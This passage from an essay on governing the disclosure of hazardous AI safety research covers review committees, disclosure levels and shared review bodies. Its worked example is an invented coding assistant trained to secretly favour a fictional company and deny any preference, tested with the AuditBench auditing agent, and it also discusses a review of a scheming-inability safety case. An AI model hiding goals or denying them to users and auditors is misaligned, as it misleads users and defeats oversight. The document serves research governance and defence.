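The requirements become stricter as the paper's claims become more important. If a paper claims that a method reduces the risk of catastrophic or deceptive failure, a named external reviewer must take part, even when an internal team fills the expert role. If people will use the claim to justify a deployment or a government decision, the decision must go to a formal body with standing members and recorded minutes, like the boards that review medical research on people.

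For each restriction, the committee completes and signs a template with five parts:

1. The threat model, which sets out who could misuse the material, how, and on what scale.
2. The plausibility of that misuse and the size of the expected harm.
3. The feasibility of reducing the risk by redaction, by publishing only aggregate results or by controlled access.
4. The level of disclosure the committee has chosen.
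5. A date or condition for reconsidering the restriction.

Any missing part is itself a reason to refuse the restriction. For the fourth part, the committee chooses one of four levels of disclosure.

| Level | What the team releases |
|---|---|
| L0, public | Code, evaluation methods, overall results, a summary of uncertainties, and data where the law allows |
| L1, public with redactions | The same kinds of material without hazardous prompts, weights or attack details, plus a logged reason |
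| L2, controlled access | Sensitive material, but only to vetted people who want to repeat or attack the work |
| L3, delayed release | The existence of the material and the reason for waiting now, and the material itself once the risk has fallen |

The ladder has no level for permanent refusal, so every restriction should lead either to access for some outsiders or to eventual release.

The committee then makes an entry in a public log, giving the disclosure level, the categories of material withheld, the date for reconsidering the decision and the names of the members who signed. The paper also names these members. Navaie expects people to reason more carefully when their own reputations are at stake, and wants anyone who disagrees to know whom to challenge.

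Anyone can contest a restriction through a public channel for corrections. They can argue that it is too broad, that the threat model doesn't support it, that the committee wasn't independent enough, or that it has continued past its end date. A new committee then reviews the case, and at least half of its members must have had no part in the original decision.

### An invented model with a hidden goal

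Suppose a university team trains an open-weight coding assistant to favour the products of a made-up software company and to deny having any preference. To test whether auditors can find this goal, the team runs the AuditBench agent on the model 16 times, and the agent finds it once. Sheshadri and colleagues also used 16 attempts for each model and tool, and their agent succeeded about six times on average with ordinary chat, so the new model hides its goal unusually well.

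The team wants to publish its paper but withhold the weights and some of the training data. Its committee might fill in the template like this. The figures are all invented.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Threat model | A dishonest company replaces the fictional goal with its own and distributes the assistant as an ordinary one, reaching perhaps 100,000 users. |
| Plausibility and expected harm | The company would need skilled staff but little money. The added chance of a successful misuse over two years is 1% if the team releases everything and 0.2% if it releases only the paper. A success would cost users about $20 million. |
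| Feasibility of reducing the risk | The team can remove the training examples that teach denial. It can also keep the model on the university's computers, where auditors can study it without taking a copy. |
| Disclosure level | L0 for the results and auditing code, L1 for the training method without the examples that teach denial, and L2 for the weights and those examples. |
| Reconsideration | After 12 months, or sooner if an auditing tool finds the goal in 12 of 16 attempts or another team publishes a model that hides as well. |

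The public log would show that the team was withholding a model and some training examples, at level L2, until a stated date. It would include the names of the three people who agreed, but not instructions for making the model.

To fill in the template, the committee has to separate the parts of the work. The auditing code helps defenders and is safe to publish, but much of the risk comes from the examples that teach the model to deny its goal. The team can also measure the condition for reconsidering, which is whether auditors can reliably find the goal. Once they can, the model is less useful for deceiving people.

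Controlled access looks practical here. The three best tools in the AuditBench tests needed more control over the model's inputs than a normal chat window allows, but they did not need access to its internal workings. The university could offer that control without handing over the weights, though researchers who study the internal workings would need deeper access.

The example also shows that none of the template's five parts covers what honest researchers lose when a release is restricted. Expected harm is $200,000 under full release and $40,000 if the team publishes only the paper, so withholding the rest avoids up to $160,000 in harm. But if hosting the model costs $60,000 and several auditing teams lose months waiting for access, the restriction may not be worth it. A committee should add these losses to the template. It should also count only the marginal risk, because withholding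 the new model achieves very little if the AuditBench pipeline would produce an equally good deceiver.

### Weaknesses in the design

The biggest problem is that the committee meets only when somebody wants to restrict something. If the lead researcher thinks the model is harmless and posts it, Navaie's procedure never starts. The procedure protects other researchers from unjustified secrecy, but it doesn't stop a team that underestimates a danger from releasing its work, and release, unlike secrecy, can't be reversed. A laboratory that adopts the procedure should also use it before releasing any model trained to deceive or any dataset known to cause broad misbehaviour.

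Another weakness is that the lead researcher, who knows the work best but has a stake in the outcome, holds one of the committee's three seats. Navaie sets no voting rule and does not specify who chooses the other two members. Suppose the majority decides, and each impartial member has an independent 16% chance of misjudging the case. Three impartial members would reach the wrong decision about 7% of the time. If the lead researcher always votes for the wrong option, the committee is wrong whenever either of the others errs, which is about 29% of the time. A single impartial reviewer would be wrong only 16% of the time. The lead researcher should therefore answer questions and leave the vote to three other people.

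At a company, the committee may contain no outsiders. The safety reviewer must have no part in the study but may work for the same employer, and an internal team can take the outside expert's place. Navaie requires a named external reviewer only for more ambitious claims, so the strength of the review depends on what the paper claims instead of how dangerous the material is. A company that describes its study of a highly deceptive model as exploratory can avoid outside review of its decision to withhold the evidence.

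Outside reviewers can find problems that a developer's own staff have missed or accepted. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) examined Google DeepMind's argument that a model was unable to work secretly against its developers. The reviewers found important gaps in the argument, which they attributed more to the state of the field than to the company. They also worried that published criticism might discourage developers from sharing such arguments. One review can't show how often outsiders catch something important, but it is a reason not to replace them with an internal team.

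This appeal process is better than none, but it has similar problems. A new committee of three needs at least two new members, so the lead researcher could sit on it again. The procedure sets no deadline for a decision. The log doesn't include the threat model, so a challenger who has seen only the log may struggle to show that the threat model is weak. The committee could publish a short version of the threat model without the hazardous details.

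Having reviewers sign their decisions publicly might discourage careless approvals, but some experts may refuse to serve if their names could appear beside a decision that later looks foolish.

Navaie has tested the code only in part. Two people scored three published papers against its eight principles and agreed fairly well, which suggests others could use the scoring system. The test did not involve a committee deciding whether to withhold research. Navaie calls the code a proposal, "not a validated intervention", and lists a trial with a conference, funder or laboratory as future work. Anyone considering the procedure should first find out whether a laboratory has used it, how long its decisions took and whether anyone appealed. If no laboratory has used it, one could start by applying it to a few of its own past decisions.

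### One shared body or many committees

Navaie's committees would be local, with a new one for each restriction, whereas a shared body would take cases from many laboratories. The closest existing proposal is the confidential panel in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026), which would examine evidence that authors cannot safely publish. A team that won't show its evidence even to the panel would have to weaken its claim.

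The panel would have five to seven members from universities and government AI safety institutes, serving three-year terms. Members would step aside from any case involving someone they had worked with in the past five years. The panel would check whether material was sensitive enough to justify secrecy, but its main job would be to judge the evidence for safety claims. It would therefore need a wider remit to decide whether a team should release a model organism.

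The best argument for laboratories to share a review committee is that its members would gain more expertise. If 40 laboratories each had two difficult cases a year and a three-person committee of their own, 120 people would each see only two cases. That is too few to learn much from, as most of Germany's research ethics committees have found. A shared committee of seven would handle all 80 cases and soon learn to recognize a dangerous dataset.

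Few people are qualified to make these decisions, and many of them have ties to the laboratories. Vishwarupe and colleagues acknowledge this, and their five-year rule could exclude many of the available experts in a field where people collaborate often. A shared body would therefore need a long list of substitutes.

Sharing a review body doesn't reduce the reading time. If three members spend ten hours each on a case, 80 cases take 2,400 hours. Divided among seven people, that is about 343 hours each, or nearly nine weeks of full-time work. Volunteers won't do that for long, so the body would need paid members. Local committees divide the same hours among more people, but small groups may struggle to find any outside experts. Navaie recognises that such requirements could favour wealthy laboratories and wants public support for poorer ones. A shared body could provide this by reviewing their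 cases for free.

A local committee can meet this week, but a shared body would have a queue. Vishwarupe and colleagues would limit their pilot to five papers per conference cycle, because NeurIPS lacks the secure computers and legal agreements to handle more. At that rate, the 80 invented cases would take 16 cycles. The shared body should therefore see only the hardest cases, and should let a single reviewer handle the simpler ones. Vishwarupe and colleagues propose single-reviewer decisions for material unrelated to weapons, hacking, deception or similar dangers, but most model organisms of misalignment would still need the full panel.

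A shared body is more consistent than separate local committees, and it reduces the unilateralist's curse when several laboratories have the same method. If five local committees each wrongly approve a harmful release 7% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 30% chance that at least one approves it, compared with 7% for a single shared committee. But when a shared body wrongly blocks something useful, it blocks it everywhere, whereas five separate committees would almost never all make that mistake. Laboratories would need a way to appeal to people outside the shared body.

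The most centralised option is compulsory review. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes a system in which high-risk organisations and researchers would have to submit results before publication to verification authorities, which might use automated classifiers to work faster. Because the authorities would be enforcing limits on research that makes AI more capable, they could approve a deceptive model built with known techniques. They could also delay a safety paper that also revealed a more efficient training method. In the United States, the system would probably face the same free-speech challenge as any other compulsory review of papers.

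A shared body could also put the most dangerous material in one place. If 40 laboratories sent it their most deceptive models and best attack collections, a thief would need to break into only one system to steal them all. Vishwarupe and colleagues would spread reviews among several secure hosts, including government institutes, universities and independent evaluators such as METR, and choose the host for each review by subject. This limits what one theft can expose, but it creates more places to protect.

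In most cases, a shared body doesn't need its own copy of the model. Its members could examine the model on the laboratory's computers, run their own tests and take away only their notes. The laboratory would have to give them enough access to check its claims. An outside host would be necessary only if the laboratory couldn't store the material safely or the reviewers didn't trust the laboratory to show them the right model.

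The two arrangements can work together. A local committee could handle ordinary restrictions and send a case to the shared body if the model hides its behaviour from current auditing tools, if an attack collection works on a model in use, or if other laboratories have the same method. Conferences and funders could require proof of that review, and websites that host models could ask for it before accepting an upload, but a company could still avoid all these checks by publishing on its own website.
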